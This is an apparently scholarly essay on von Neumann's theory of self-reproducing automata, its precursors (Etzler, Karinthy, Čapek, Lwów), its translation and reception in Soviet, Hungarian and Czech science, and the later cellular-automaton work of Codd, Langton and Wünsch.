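# Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and his singularity remark outside the English-speaking world

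## What von Neumann proposed: machines that copy and improve themselves

A self-reproducing automaton is a machine, physical or purely abstract, that builds a working copy of itself, including its instructions. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) worked out the logic of one between 1948 and 1953. He came from Budapest, where he earned a doctorate in mathematics, and he also earned a chemistry degree in Zurich. From 1933 until his death he was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He co-invented game theory. He became interested in computers through the calculations for the atomic bomb. He then turned to living things because he wanted to know how anyone could design and understand very large computers, and living things are far more complicated than any computer yet can reproduce.

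Von Neumann's ideas found readers well beyond the English-speaking world, as did his remark about technology approaching "some essential singularity", which his friend Stanisław Ulam reported after von Neumann's death. In the same decades, Soviet, Polish and German authors wrote about factories that build factories and machines that multiply beyond anyone's control. To judge which of them owed something to von Neumann, we need to know what he proposed, because the popular picture of a "von Neumann machine" combines several things that he kept separate or never discussed.

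### Can a machine build something as complicated as itself?

Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves and descend from much simpler ancestors, but everyday experience suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. As von Neumann argued in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a posthumous book that Arthur Burks edited and completed, a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. To make another machine, it must hold a full description of that machine and also the equipment to carry it out, so every step of manufacture ought to lose some complexity.

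Von Neumann wanted to settle the conflict with machines simple enough to understand completely. He started with about a dozen kinds of elementary parts and asked what a machine could assemble from them. If he chose parts as capable as whole organisms, he would be assuming the answer, but if he chose parts as small as atoms, the physics would obscure the question. He admitted that he had only common sense to guide his choice between those extremes.

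### Three units and a tape

*The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which von Neumann presented at a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, describes a design with three working units.

- A, the building unit, takes a tape that describes any machine and assembles that machine from loose parts. This makes A a universal constructor: it can build whatever the given stock of parts allows.
- B, the copying unit, duplicates a tape mark for mark, whatever the marks mean.
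- C, the control unit, switches A and B on in the right order.

This assembly starts with a tape describing some machine X. C starts A, which builds X. C then starts B, which copies the tape, and the copy goes into X. Finally, C releases X. This process only manufactures X, but A, B and C are made of the same stock parts as everything else, so a designer can write a tape that describes A+B+C. With that tape loaded, the assembly builds and releases another A+B+C carrying the same tape, and the new machine can repeat the process.

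Von Neumann avoided an infinite regress by leaving the tape out of the machine's description of itself. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter from a NASA study of self-replicating systems, lists this regress among the usual objections. A machine that makes a complete copy of itself needs a complete description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. In von Neumann's design, the tape describes only A, B and C. The offspring still gets a tape because B copies the marks without decoding them, so the same marks are used once as instructions and once as material to copy.

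Von Neumann also showed that his argument was not circular. A, B and C must work for any X, so the designer can finish all three before choosing A+B+C as X. In a later version of the theory, set on a grid of cells, he quantified the regress. A machine that fits into a rectangle of α by β cells has at most αβ cells, but a tape that lists the state of every cell in the rectangle, with punctuation, needs at least 2αβ + 12. Because the plan cannot fit inside the machine it describes, he laid it out in a line of cells next to the machine.

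In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann considered a machine that copies itself by inspecting its own parts instead of reading a description from a tape. He treated this as possible but clumsy. By 1952 he had a stronger objection, because inspection means sending test signals into a working machine, and those signals may activate parts of it and so change what is being inspected. A tape is inactive, so reading it avoids this problem. He also thought it "very likely" that any method of copying a machine without a description would run into logical paradoxes, but he gave no proof.

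The Illinois lecture also reverses the order of work. B copies the tape first, and A uses up one copy while it builds. Burks worked out in an editorial note that if B makes only two copies, the offspring gets the last tape and the parent has none. B must make three copies for both machines to reproduce again.

### An extra device and a misprint

Suppose the designer wants the machine to carry something useful, a device F. Let F be a gripping arm made of two girders and a muscle (the illustration is not von Neumann's, but both parts are on his list). The designer adds the arm to the tape and loads the tape into a plain A+B+C. The generations then run like this:

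- parent: A+B+C, with a tape describing A+B+C+F
- child: A+B+C+F, with the same tape
- grandchild: A+B+C+F, with the same tape

The child has an arm that its parent lacked, and every later generation inherits it. In the 1948 lecture, the machine builds F as a separate by-product alongside each offspring. Von Neumann compared this to a gene, which duplicates itself and also stimulates the production of an enzyme.

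An entry on the tape can change by accident. If the change is in the description of the arm, so that "muscle" becomes "girder", A builds a machine with a rigid arm, F′, and B copies the altered tape just as it would have copied the original. The machine still reproduces, and all its descendants inherit the mutation and have rigid arms. If the change is in the description of A, B or C, the child usually cannot reproduce.

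Damage to the machine itself is not inherited, because only changes to the tape are passed on. A broken element in A, B or C will usually stop reproduction immediately. A bent arm doesn't stop it, and the next generation gets a sound arm because the tape still describes one. Von Neumann did not spell out the case of the bent arm, but it follows from his scheme. He also proposed that self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations, in order to exclude growing crystals, which also make more of themselves.

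### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Above that level, the process "can become explosive", by which he meant that each machine produces others more complex and capable than itself, not that the number of machines grows rapidly. He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the critical level, but he said that he had no good estimate.

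He cared about the threshold because it removed the conflict between machines and organisms. Both could obey the same rule while lying on different sides of the threshold. He also had a practical interest in the subject. Burks recalled that von Neumann thought a theory of complicated systems was essential before anyone could build very large computers. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical chapter on self-reproducing machines, goes further and presents reproduction and evolution as his way to get machines that solve hard problems. That reading is plausible, but on the manuscript page it relies on, von Neumann only asks whether evolution could lead from less efficient automata to more efficient ones.

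The A+B+C design supports only part of the threshold claim, because it shows that complexity need not fall from parent to child but not that it can rise unaided. The child in the example surpasses its parent only because somebody had already added a description of the arm to the tape. An unplanned increase would require lucky errors on the tape and some process that favours them. Von Neumann said little about this. He had not defined complexity, and he compared his position with that of physicists who worked on simple systems for a long time before they could extract the right concepts of energy and entropy. In his manuscript, he listed evolution as the last of five main questions and left it open, partly because "efficiency" had no clear meaning. He could imagine a machine that rewrites its own tape in response to experience, but thought the idea needed far more work.

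Von Neumann showed that a changed machine can go on reproducing. *From Idea to Reality* credits him with showing how inherited changes make such machines more complex, which is a little generous. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) credits the "evoloops" of 1999 with demonstrating Darwinian evolution on a deterministic grid. Evoloops descend from a much smaller self-copying pattern by Christopher Langton.

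### Floating parts and a grid of cells

Von Neumann pictured his machine in two settings. The earlier one is the kinematic model, in which the machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks reconstructed the details from listeners' notes and memories of three talks that von Neumann gave to friends in Princeton in June 1948. Four of the eight kinds of part handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts to nothing when stimulated, an organ that welds two parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. The machine identifies whatever bumps into it by testing it. For example, a girder carries no signal, and a muscle shortens. To join two girders, the machine uses muscles to pull their ends together and then welds them.

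Ulam suggested that a grid would suit mathematics better, and this led to the cellular model. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all change in step according to the same local rule. Von Neumann's grid is an endless sheet of squares. Each square has 29 possible states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Eight carry ordinary signals, with an idle and an active state for each of the four directions. Another eight carry special signals, which mainly turn blank cells into working ones and back again. Four act as junctions, which combine, split and delay signals. The remaining eight occur only briefly, while a blank cell is turning into something else. To build, the machine grows an arm of signal-carrying cells into blank territory and sets the cells there one at a time. An object "moves" only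 if the machine erases it in one place and writes it again in another.

*From Idea to Reality* reports that the mathematician John Kemeny put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells, and simulating a single reproduction would need at least twice that. (Von Neumann's guess of "millions" counted mechanical parts, so it does not conflict with Kemeny's figure.) No computer of the 1950s could have run it. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which he and R. Nobili completed in 1994 after extending the 29-state rule to simplify the design. Von Neumann had stopped writing in 1953 with the tape unit unfinished, and Burks corrected the errors and supplied the missing end. Von Neumann left almost nothing on three further models he had in mind: one using neuron-like cells, one continuous and one probabilistic.

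Von Neumann's kinematic model left out much of what building such a machine would require. He set energy aside, perhaps to bring it in later by adding a battery to the list of parts. The model also omits raw materials, because finished parts drift past the machine. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that by starting from ready-made parts, "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half.

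The design also has no means of repairing itself, and *From Idea to Reality* judges it very vulnerable to outside damage. *Theoretical Background* points out that a machine on the grid cannot find out what state an unfamiliar cell is in, so it could hardly diagnose a fault. Von Neumann thought hard about faults, but he treated them as a separate problem. He admired the way organisms keep working despite errors and block off what they cannot correct, and in 1952 he gave a course of lectures on making reliable systems from unreliable components. He never applied that work to the self-reproducing machine. Later authors who dwell on mines, furnaces and power supply are working on a part of the problem that he set aside.

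### What foreign readers could find in English

The 1948 lecture was published in 1951, and again in 1963 in von Neumann's collected works. It describes the three units, the tape, the by-product F, the mutations and the threshold, but it has no grid and little mechanical detail. Burks lists five works by von Neumann on automata. Among those printed before 1966, only this lecture sets out the self-reproducing machine.

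Many more people learned of the idea from *Man Viewed as a Machine* (Kemeny, 1955), which appeared in *Scientific American* in April 1955, eleven years before von Neumann's manuscript was published. Von Neumann had given four lectures at Princeton in March 1953, the last of them on self-reproduction. He had already promised his manuscript to the University of Illinois Press and did not want to write up the lectures, so Kemeny wrote an article based on them and the manuscript's first two chapters. Kemeny answered the objection that no machine can copy itself out of nothing by pointing out that humans can't either. He argued that living things are distinguished by their ability to make others like themselves from the inert matter around them.

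According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), only a few specialists who had heard von Neumann speak knew of the theory before Kemeny's article. This overlooks the 1951 volume but is probably right about the general public. Von Neumann did not seek publicity. When Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, joked to him that reproducing machines might call for "a new Kinsey report", von Neumann replied that he had had no contact with the press.

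Von Neumann wrote *The Computer and the Brain* in 1955 and 1956, and it was published in 1958. It reuses much of the first three Princeton lectures and compares computers with the nervous system, so a reader who had only that book would not have learned how to build a self-reproducing machine. The full theory, including the Illinois lectures and the grid, did not appear until Burks's edition of 1966. Foreign editions of these texts came out on different dates.

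### Moore's artificial living plants

In October 1956, Scientific American published another article on the subject, "Artificial Living Plants" by the American mathematician Edward F. Moore. Moore doubted that anyone would ever build the floating machine, which would be useful only as a demonstration. He wanted one that could earn money. Freitas and Merkle reprint the article's main passages and call it the first known proposal for a practical use of such machines.

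Moore's machine would stand on a seashore, run on sunlight and take its materials from the air, the water and the sand. It would refine them, make them into wires, gears and pipes, and assemble these into another machine like itself. The owners would then harvest the machines as farmers harvest cotton, for example for the magnesium in their frames. Later models might colonise deserts or the surface of the ocean. Since a machine collects sunlight over its surface but needs energy in proportion to its mass, Moore expected the machines to be small or very thin, with wheels or a propeller to carry new machines away from the ones that built them. He thought the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, and several decades and hundreds of millions of dollars if it did not.

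Self-reproducing plants were attractive because their numbers could grow exponentially. An ordinary factory turns out goods at a steady rate, while one plant whose population doubled every year would become more than a billion (2³⁰) in thirty years. Moore recognized that the plants "could not be allowed to reproduce indefinitely", because they would fill the oceans and the continents, and he suggested building in an urge to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them. He also advised against giving a plant the ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". Engineers still argue over that advice. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben consider whether to allow evolution in a self-replicating machine that would build copies of itself from local materials on the Moon.

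### Copying, evolving and running out of control

Moore's harvest is meant to prevent runaway replication, in which machines multiply until their makers can no longer stop or direct them. His ban on evolution is meant to keep the descendants the same as the original design. Runaway replication does not require evolution. Moore's billion plants are all alike, and they would keep multiplying if they had sunlight and nobody collected them. Evolution can also stay under control. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli was evolving patterns of numbers on the computer at von Neumann's institute, working at night when nobody else needed it.

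Plain copying requires very little machinery. In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose described a set of hooked wooden blocks that move and collide only when someone shakes the channel holding them. A joined pair placed among loose blocks makes them link into pairs of the same pattern. The simplest set has only two possible patterns and no room for improvement. Yet *From Idea to Reality* recounts that when Penrose's film of his models was shown at a genetics congress in 1958, the *Montreal Gazette* published concerns about an artificial replicator getting "out of control".

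Von Neumann gave no such warning in his accounts of self-reproduction, neither in the 1948 lecture nor in the Illinois lecture and the manuscript that Burks published. In the discussion printed after the 1948 lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch does mention a machine "running amuck", but he meant the brain of a psychiatric patient. In Illinois von Neumann remarked that the independent parts of an organism can turn against one another, which is a breakdown inside a single machine.

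He came closest to the subject in the manuscript, where he distinguished machines that produce one offspring from machines that go on producing offspring "without ever stopping". He worried that the second kind might jam. A parent that always built in the same spot would try to put its second child on top of its first, and the first, by then active, would interfere and disrupt all further reproduction. He proposed an arithmetical rule that shifts the building site each time, so that no two descendants in any generation ever interfere with each other and the multiplication can continue.

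## Borrowed or independently invented: how to tell, and what existed before 1948

When a later author abroad describes machines that build copies of themselves, the idea can have one of three origins. The origin is direct if the author used von Neumann's own texts, such as the 1948 lecture. It is mediated if the author met the idea in someone else's account, such as Kemeny's article or the survey by the American engineer Claude Shannon, *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958). It is independent if the author reached the idea without either, even if it came from an old novel, because the label only means independent of von Neumann. One author can need two labels, for example if they think up a self-building factory alone and years later take the instruction tape from von Neumann.

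### The argument for a borrowing

Often nobody has left a statement either way. The case for a borrowing then needs four premises:

1. The author could have read or heard the source.
2. The dates fit.
3. The author's work shares a feature that is peculiar to the source.
4. No earlier source explains that feature as well.

Even if all four hold, the borrowing is only probable, because two people can invent the same thing.

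Access to von Neumann's theory is hard to rule out, because the theory also spread through private talks and an unpublished manuscript. Even if no library in Moscow or Warsaw had the 1951 volume, somebody there could have learned the theory from a letter or a visitor. On the other hand, a library copy doesn't prove that anyone read it.

Dates are more useful for ruling out a borrowing than for establishing one. Nothing written well before 1948 can derive from the theory, including the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's 1941 notes on self-building factories. A later publication date doesn't establish borrowing, because the author may have had the idea long before publishing it. A story published in 1958, for example, may have been written ten years earlier. Von Neumann may also have talked about automata before anyone took notes, so the 1948 cut-off is uncertain by a few years.

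The evidence for borrowing depends mostly on the shared feature being peculiar, which can be judged only against the sources people have searched. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, traced the early history of self-reproducing and evolving machines, and they acknowledge that they searched mainly in English. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their 2020 book, presents von Neumann as the first to think of a general-purpose manufacturing machine that can also make itself. Taylor (2024) corrected this in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, reporting such machines in a book from 1833.

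The remaining premise, that no earlier source explains the feature as well, is often false. Charles Darwin's theory and the sight of an automated factory are enough to suggest machines that breed and evolve, and English readers had both from 1859. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, imagined in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper a time when machines would have developed reproductive organs. In about 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall described to a Cambridge debating club a machine that "might make others like itself". Its descendants would vary slightly, and those best suited to their surroundings would last longest. Marshall's talk was not published until 1994, so hardly anyone can have borrowed from it.

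When George Eliot published an essay on self-reproducing machines in 1879, Butler took its resemblance to his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as a sign that she had "cribbed" it. Taylor and Dorin consider the truth more complicated, because although Eliot could have read the novel, many people were discussing the subject by then. One of her characters, asked where these ideas came from, answers that they seem "to be flying around in the air with other germs".

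A citation, or the author's own statement, is better evidence than any resemblance. The novelist E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, so it is reasonable to look for Butler in *The Machine Stops* (1909), Forster's story about people who degenerate because a machine does everything for them. A missing citation is much weaker evidence, because popular articles and short stories have no footnotes, and a reader who picked up the idea from one might never have learned whose it was. Citations can also mislead, since an author may discover von Neumann after having the idea and cite him for respectability. People who describe the origin of an idea decades later may mix what they thought then with what they have read since.

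### Which features point to von Neumann

As far as anyone knows, the double use of the description tape and the complexity threshold are unique to von Neumann.

A tape that a machine both reads and copies is strong evidence of borrowing in a text from 1955 but weaker evidence in one from 1975. Von Neumann distinguished these two uses of a self-description several years before molecular biologists did, according to a later article in Scientific American. (The article matches his copying step with transcription, in which a cell makes RNA from DNA. The copying of DNA before a cell divides is the closer parallel, because that copy goes to the offspring.) Once biologists had published their account of the cell, an author could get the double use from a book on genetics, so the tape in a later text needs support from a citation or from some detail that biology doesn't supply.

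*From Idea to Reality* traces von Neumann's design to Alan Turing's 1937 paper on a universal computing machine. Von Neumann changed Turing's scheme so that the machine's input and output consist of the same materials as the machine, which lets it build things rather than only calculate. Another reader of Turing's paper could have taken the same step.

The threshold isn't in biology textbooks, so it stays useful as a marker of borrowing for longer. But writers can come close to it by accident. Many people have remarked that machines make only simpler things, or that machines will one day design better machines. Neither remark points to von Neumann unless the text also describes a critical level of complexity that separates the two cases.

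Everything else that people associate with a "von Neumann machine" was already a familiar idea by 1948. In 1844 the novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli called "machines making machines" a mystery of mysteries in a description of industrial Manchester. Writers had discussed machine evolution in print since Butler. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, documents that machines escaping control were a staple of American magazines. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines reproduce, learn to design their own offspring and replace humanity. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), published two years before Kemeny's article, self-manufacturing war robots become so dangerous that their designers leave them to reproduce alone. We therefore can't infer much about von Neumann's influence from a plot about multiplying machines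 by Anatoly Dneprov or Stanisław Lem without looking at the details.

Even Moore's advice to keep artificial plants from evolving had a precedent. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies that reproduce by building new ones beside themselves. He also predicted that people would use artificial life for their own ends and not let it "evolve freely except for experimental purposes".

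### Three works that came too early

A method for detecting borrowings from von Neumann should find none in works that appeared before he had a theory. Three such works are by authors born in central Europe. Their dates rule out borrowing, so we can test the method by ignoring the dates and checking whether the contents alone would have misled anyone.

The German inventor John Adolphus Etzler (born in 1791) emigrated to the United States in the 1820s. In Pittsburgh in 1833 he published *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men, Without Labor*, which promised to abolish work within ten years. A few kinds of general-purpose machine, driven by wind, waves, tides and sunlight, would supply everything people needed. Only the first machines and moulds would cost anything. After that, the machines would make more machines and moulds, which, as Taylor quotes him, "may then be multiplied to any number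 required, without any labor or expense".

Etzler assumed that one installation could make nine more in a year, giving ten in the third year, 100 in the fourth and 1,000 in the fifth. Each would do the work of 1,000 men, worth $200,000 a year, so the fifth year would bring in $200 million on an initial outlay of $200,000 to $300,000. After another five years at that rate, the installations would cover the world. Moore made essentially the same economic case in 1956, with doubling instead of tenfold growth. An author who stresses that self-reproducing factories grow exponentially and pay for themselves need not have got the idea from von Neumann or Moore.

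Taylor thinks Etzler's mould is partly an early version of the tape, because a mould stores the form of an object, and Etzler's machines make the moulds as well as the objects. Earlier, in 1802, the English theologian William Paley imagined a watch that contained a mould, or lathes and files, for making another watch. But Taylor points out that it is unclear how a machine could contain a mould of itself. He suggests that a group of machines might together contain all the moulds needed, each with moulds for different parts, though moulds would still allow far less heritable change than a coded tape.

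Etzler also never explains how a machine copies a mould. Von Neumann gave that job to his copying unit, and it is the most important step in his design. Etzler's machines don't quite reproduce themselves either, because somebody must still transport and assemble the pieces they make. He got the idea of machines that multiply from factories alone. He doesn't mention evolution, and Darwin's book came out 26 years later.

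The second work comes from Budapest, von Neumann's home city. In 1916 the humorist Frigyes Karinthy, who had translated *Gulliver's Travels* into Hungarian, published a sequel, *Utazás Faremidóba* (*Voyage to Faremido*). A bird-shaped machine lifts Gulliver out of his seaplane at the start of the First World War and takes him to a planet whose inhabitants are all machines. They build others of their kind in a factory from metals and minerals, then start the power sources inside the finished bodies. Six or seven of them work on each new machine and check every part, so that the machine leaves the factory without a fault.

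Karinthy's account has none of the distinctive features of von Neumann's. It assumes that a machine can build its equal, which von Neumann thought needed explaining. The new machine receives no coded description, and the careful checking would remove the small errors that evolution needs. Butler's *Erewhon* had already described reproduction by a group instead of an individual.

The argument that von Neumann borrowed from Karinthy fails because their work has nothing in common beyond machines that make machines, an idea he could have met in many other places. He could have read Karinthy, since he was twelve at the time, lived in Budapest and read Hungarian.

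Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", comes closest to von Neumann's self-reproducing automata. The robots are made of biochemical material and look human. They do nearly all the work in the factory that makes them, but the humans keep the formula for their living substance secret, in a safe. After a revolt, the robots surround the factory and its staff, who are the last people alive. The staff realise that the written formula is all they have to bargain with, because without it the robots will wear out and die off. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* compares the formula to the robots' DNA.

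That comparison is only half right. The robots would have to read the formula to build more robots, as von Neumann's machine reads its tape, but no robot receives a copy of it. The plot depends on this, because the besieged humans would have nothing to offer if every robot left the factory with the formula inside it. Someone who found the play without a date might well suspect a debt to von Neumann, since written instructions matter so much in it. They would have to ask who copies the instructions to see that the suspicion was wrong.

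### Did part of the idea come from Lwów?

Influence might also have run the other way, from Poland to von Neumann. Ulam studied in Lwów (then in Poland, now Lviv, Ukraine), where the mathematicians did much of their work in cafés. In *Memories from the Scottish Café*, Ulam (1969) recalled that "in 1929 or 1930" his older colleague Stanisław Mazur asked whether certain automata could exist, given a supply of inert material around them. In the English translation, these automata would "give an answer to themselves", which makes little sense. The original must have meant that they would reproduce themselves, since only then would they need the material. Ulam added that he and Mazur discussed the idea very abstractly, wrote nothing down, and anticipated theories such as von Neumann's.

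Von Neumann could have heard about this. His first visit to Lwów, for a congress in 1927, was too early, but Ulam began to correspond with him in late 1934 and met him in Warsaw the following year. *Vita*, a set of extracts from Ulam's memoirs, describes long car journeys in America during which the two talked nonstop. Von Neumann also spent a few days with the Lwów group in 1938, when he gave a lecture and wrote problems in the group's notebook at the Scottish Café.

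However, von Neumann got at most the question from Lwów. Ulam remembered only that question and one condition, the inert material, which resembles the loose parts around von Neumann's floating machine. He didn't mention a threshold or a description that the automaton reads and copies. The conversation also couldn't have started from Turing's universal machine, as von Neumann's solution did, because Turing's paper came about seven years later.

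Even that much rests on Ulam's memory, some forty years after the event. He wrote for the Polish Mathematical Society three years after Burks's edition had made the full theory available, and his phrase about inert material resembles Kemeny's 1955 popular account of the problem. He may have recalled the conversation accurately but described it in later terms. The lack of a written record isn't evidence against his account, because in *Vita* he calls the Lwów mathematicians "somewhat reluctant to publish", and the café notebook did not yet exist. In the summer of 1939 Mazur talked of burying their unpublished joint results in a box near the goalposts of a football field.

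Ulam claimed only that he and Mazur had thought of the problem early. He did not say he ever told von Neumann about it. The evidence is firmer that von Neumann owed the grid of cells to Ulam, a Lwów mathematician, who suggested it to him about twenty years after the conversation with Mazur.

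## Automata theory in translation and in the work of foreign mathematicians

Only the 1948 lecture and the book that Burks published in 1966 gave readers in Moscow, Budapest or Prague von Neumann's own account of the self-reproducing machine. His other papers on automata deal with different problems, so translating one of them could make his name familiar in a country without introducing the machine, as happened at first in the Soviet Union.

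### The editions

Library catalogues or the books themselves confirm these editions:

| Year | Language | Edition | Does it contain the self-reproducing machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | English | *Automata Studies*, Princeton | No |
| 1956 | Russian | *Avtomaty*, Moscow | No |
| 1963 | English | *Collected Works*, volume V, Pergamon Press | Yes, the 1948 lecture |
| 1965 | Hungarian | *Válogatott előadások és tanulmányok*, Budapest | Probably, the 1948 lecture |
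| 1966 | English | *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, Urbana and London | Yes, the full theory |
| 2003 | Hungarian | *Neumann János válogatott írásai*, Budapest | Yes, the 1948 lecture |
| 2023 | Hungarian | Expanded edition of the 2003 volume | Yes, the 1948 lecture |

The Russian volume, *Avtomaty* (Shannon and McCarthy, 1956), is a translation of the Princeton collection *Automata studies* (Shannon and McCarthy, 1956). Some bibliographies date it to 1958. A Slovak library catalogue dates the book to 1956, calls it a first edition and names the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov as translator, so 1958 is probably a slip or the date of a later printing. The Russian publication details of *A logical calculus of the ideas immanent in nervous activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which describes nerve cells as logical switches, also support the 1956 date. They place that paper on pages 363–384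 of *Avtomaty*. The English volume has only 285 pages and doesn't include the paper, so the Moscow editors evidently added material.

Von Neumann's paper in the collection is about getting reliable results from unreliable parts and does not describe a machine that builds machines. A Soviet engineer in 1956 could therefore know him well as a theorist of automata without knowing about the universal constructor or the description tape.

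Even so, *Avtomaty* came out early by Soviet standards. Dmitri Pospelov recalls in *Очерки истории информатики в России* (Pospelov and Fet, 1998), a collection of essays on the history of computing in Russia, that Soviet libraries kept Wiener's *Cybernetics* of 1948 in closed stacks. Wiener had argued that the same principles of control apply to organisms, machines and societies, whereas in official philosophy the higher forms of matter could not be reduced to the lower ones. The Russian edition of *Cybernetics* appeared only in 1958, two years after *Avtomaty*.

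According to Russian bibliographies, von Neumann's 1948 lecture on automata came out in Russian in 1960, as an appendix to Alan Turing's essay on whether a machine can think, and the publisher Mir brought out his 1966 book on self-reproducing automata in 1971. If the 1960 date is right, the lecture was available in Russian a year before Andrei Kolmogorov lectured in Moscow on automata and life.

Hungary's first collection of von Neumann's writings came out in 1965, from a publisher of books on economics and law. It combined his late essays with early papers on game theory. László Ropolyi, who edited the later volumes, writes in his preface to *Neumann János válogatott írásai* (Neumann, 2023) that the book includes most of those late essays. The automata lecture is in the 2003 and 2023 volumes, so it was probably in the 1965 one as well.

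Ropolyi writes almost nothing about self-reproduction in the 2023 preface. Automata are mentioned among several subjects for which von Neumann built the mathematics from experience, as von Neumann had for games. Artificial life appears only once, in a list of fields in which Wikipedia still treats him as relevant. The list begins with artificial life and ends with the technological singularity. The editors revised the translation of the lecture. They had just translated part of von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC computer, where his vocabulary was still unsettled, and they adjusted a few passages in the older translations to match.

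Von Neumann published a German text on the development and use of new mathematical machines in Düsseldorf in September 1954, and Shannon includes it in his list of von Neumann's works. It appeared two years before *Avtomaty*, but it is about computers rather than automata theory. Later authors cite versions of the 1948 lecture in Vittorio Somenzi's Italian anthology *La filosofia degli automi* (1965), in the German magazine *Kursbuch* (1967) and as a small French book (1996). They also cite a 1975 Japanese edition of the 1966 book. These citations are weaker evidence than a catalogue, because authors copy dates from one another. No Polish or Chinese edition of the automata papers is known from these decades, though an anthology may contain one. A Polish reader would probably have used English or Russian.

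### Manuscripts that circulated before the books

These dates are only a partial guide to when people read von Neumann's work, because some of it circulated before publication. In 1968 the Prague physician Zdeněk Wünsch reviewed von Neumann's 1966 book for the Czech journal *Kybernetika*. He wrote that until then only a few people had copies of the mimeographed fragments and lecture notes. He added that these had inspired a whole series of studies, and that authors had often cited them even though most readers could not get hold of them.

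The review suggests that an author writing in 1964 may have had the notes, even though the book didn't come out until 1966. The notes could have reached a few people at any time after the lectures of 1948 and 1949.

Wünsch's remark also weakens citations as evidence that an author had read an unpublished von Neumann manuscript. If few people had the text but many cited it, some of them must have known it only from other people's accounts.

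Such material had reached Prague by the summer of 1968. Wünsch, who worked in the cybernetics department of a medical faculty there, was by then citing technical reports from the University of Michigan, a research report from IBM and a manuscript by the American computer scientist Michael Arbib. He cited von Neumann only in English. The date of a translation hardly matters for a scientist with contacts like these. It matters more for a novelist, who was less likely to be sent such papers and would have relied on bookshops and magazines.

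He saw the book as more than a historical document. He thought the grid design had lost some of its practical interest because others had since found more elegant ones. But he recommended the book for showing why von Neumann had made the demands he did, and added that many of the problems von Neumann set himself were still unsolved.

### What a Prague survey made of the problem

Later that year, the same journal published Wünsch's (1968) survey of the field, *Reprodukující se automaty* ("Reproducing Automata"). Wünsch regarded von Neumann's problem as solved in principle. The reproduction of living things remained open, and he was unsure how much the models could help explain it.

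He began by defining reproduction. A pattern A on the grid has reproduced if an identical pattern A′, shifted but not turned or flipped, later appears elsewhere without overlapping A. This definition is too broad, because under a rule by which every lit cell lights the cell next to it, a single lit cell would count as a self-reproducing automaton. Von Neumann excluded such cases by requiring the machine to be a universal constructor.

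Wünsch thought the requirement of universal construction was open to debate, and Langton dropped it in 1984. As Freitas and Merkle recount, Langton observed that living things aren't universal constructors, and he designed a loop of 86 cells that copies itself and builds nothing else. By 1993 James Reggia and colleagues had a pattern of five cells that copies itself in 17 steps. These loops still use their instructions twice, once to build the new loop and once to copy the instructions into it.

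The self-reproducing loops of Langton and his successors are hard to reconcile with von Neumann's complexity threshold. Von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of parts to make another as complex as itself, yet a five-cell pattern can do it. The loops need few cells because much of the copying process is built into the rule. Wünsch had already seen the difficulty in 1968. He wrote that the threshold must depend on the chosen parts and the laws of the grid, and that nobody had defined "minimal complexity" exactly.

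Wünsch compared designs by the British-born computer scientist Edgar Codd and by Arbib. Codd's cells have only eight states, compared with 29 for von Neumann's. Arbib's cells each have 2²⁷⁹ possible states, with room for a program of 22 instructions, and they can join together and move as a block, which von Neumann's can't. Arbib's machine is easy to follow, but much of the complexity is inside the cell. Codd's design has simple cells but needs a huge machine. Freitas and Merkle put its size at about 100 million cells, which John Devore later cut to 94,794.

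Codd's construction runs in three phases:

1. The parent lays down the body of the offspring as an inert pattern of 0s and 1s, the same two states it uses for the tape.
2. A signal travels along the lines of 1s and coats them with 2s, rather like insulation on a wire.
3. Further signals set the switches at the junctions, and the offspring can start work.

The body is inert while the parent builds it, so it cannot interfere with the parent. Von Neumann had chosen to build inactive offspring for the same reason.

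Another American, James Thatcher, described the constructor as a computer with a second output. An ordinary Turing machine moves along a tape, writes and erases marks, jumps to another instruction under certain conditions, and stops. Thatcher added commands that move a building head up, down, left or right, place a chosen state in the cell below it, and send a starting signal. He proved that a program in this language can carry out any mechanical procedure for turning numbers into machines. So if the grid can house such a machine, building raises no questions of principle beyond those raised by computing.

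The most surprising result in Wünsch's survey came from the logician John Myhill, who used the theory of computable functions to show that a finite program can let its descendants improve without limit and without random mutations. In von Neumann's scheme, unplanned improvement comes from inherited mutations on the tape that happen to be helpful. Myhill's machines would not need such mutations, because the first program already contains the whole course of improvement. However, his theory is purely axiomatic and does not show how to build such a machine from particular parts.

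Wünsch also addressed a paradox that the biologist Robert Rosen had claimed to find in the notion of a self-reproducing automaton. He answered that the tape is a set of directions that a certain machine can follow in a certain world, not a complete description of the machine. The properties of that world and its parts need not be written on the tape.

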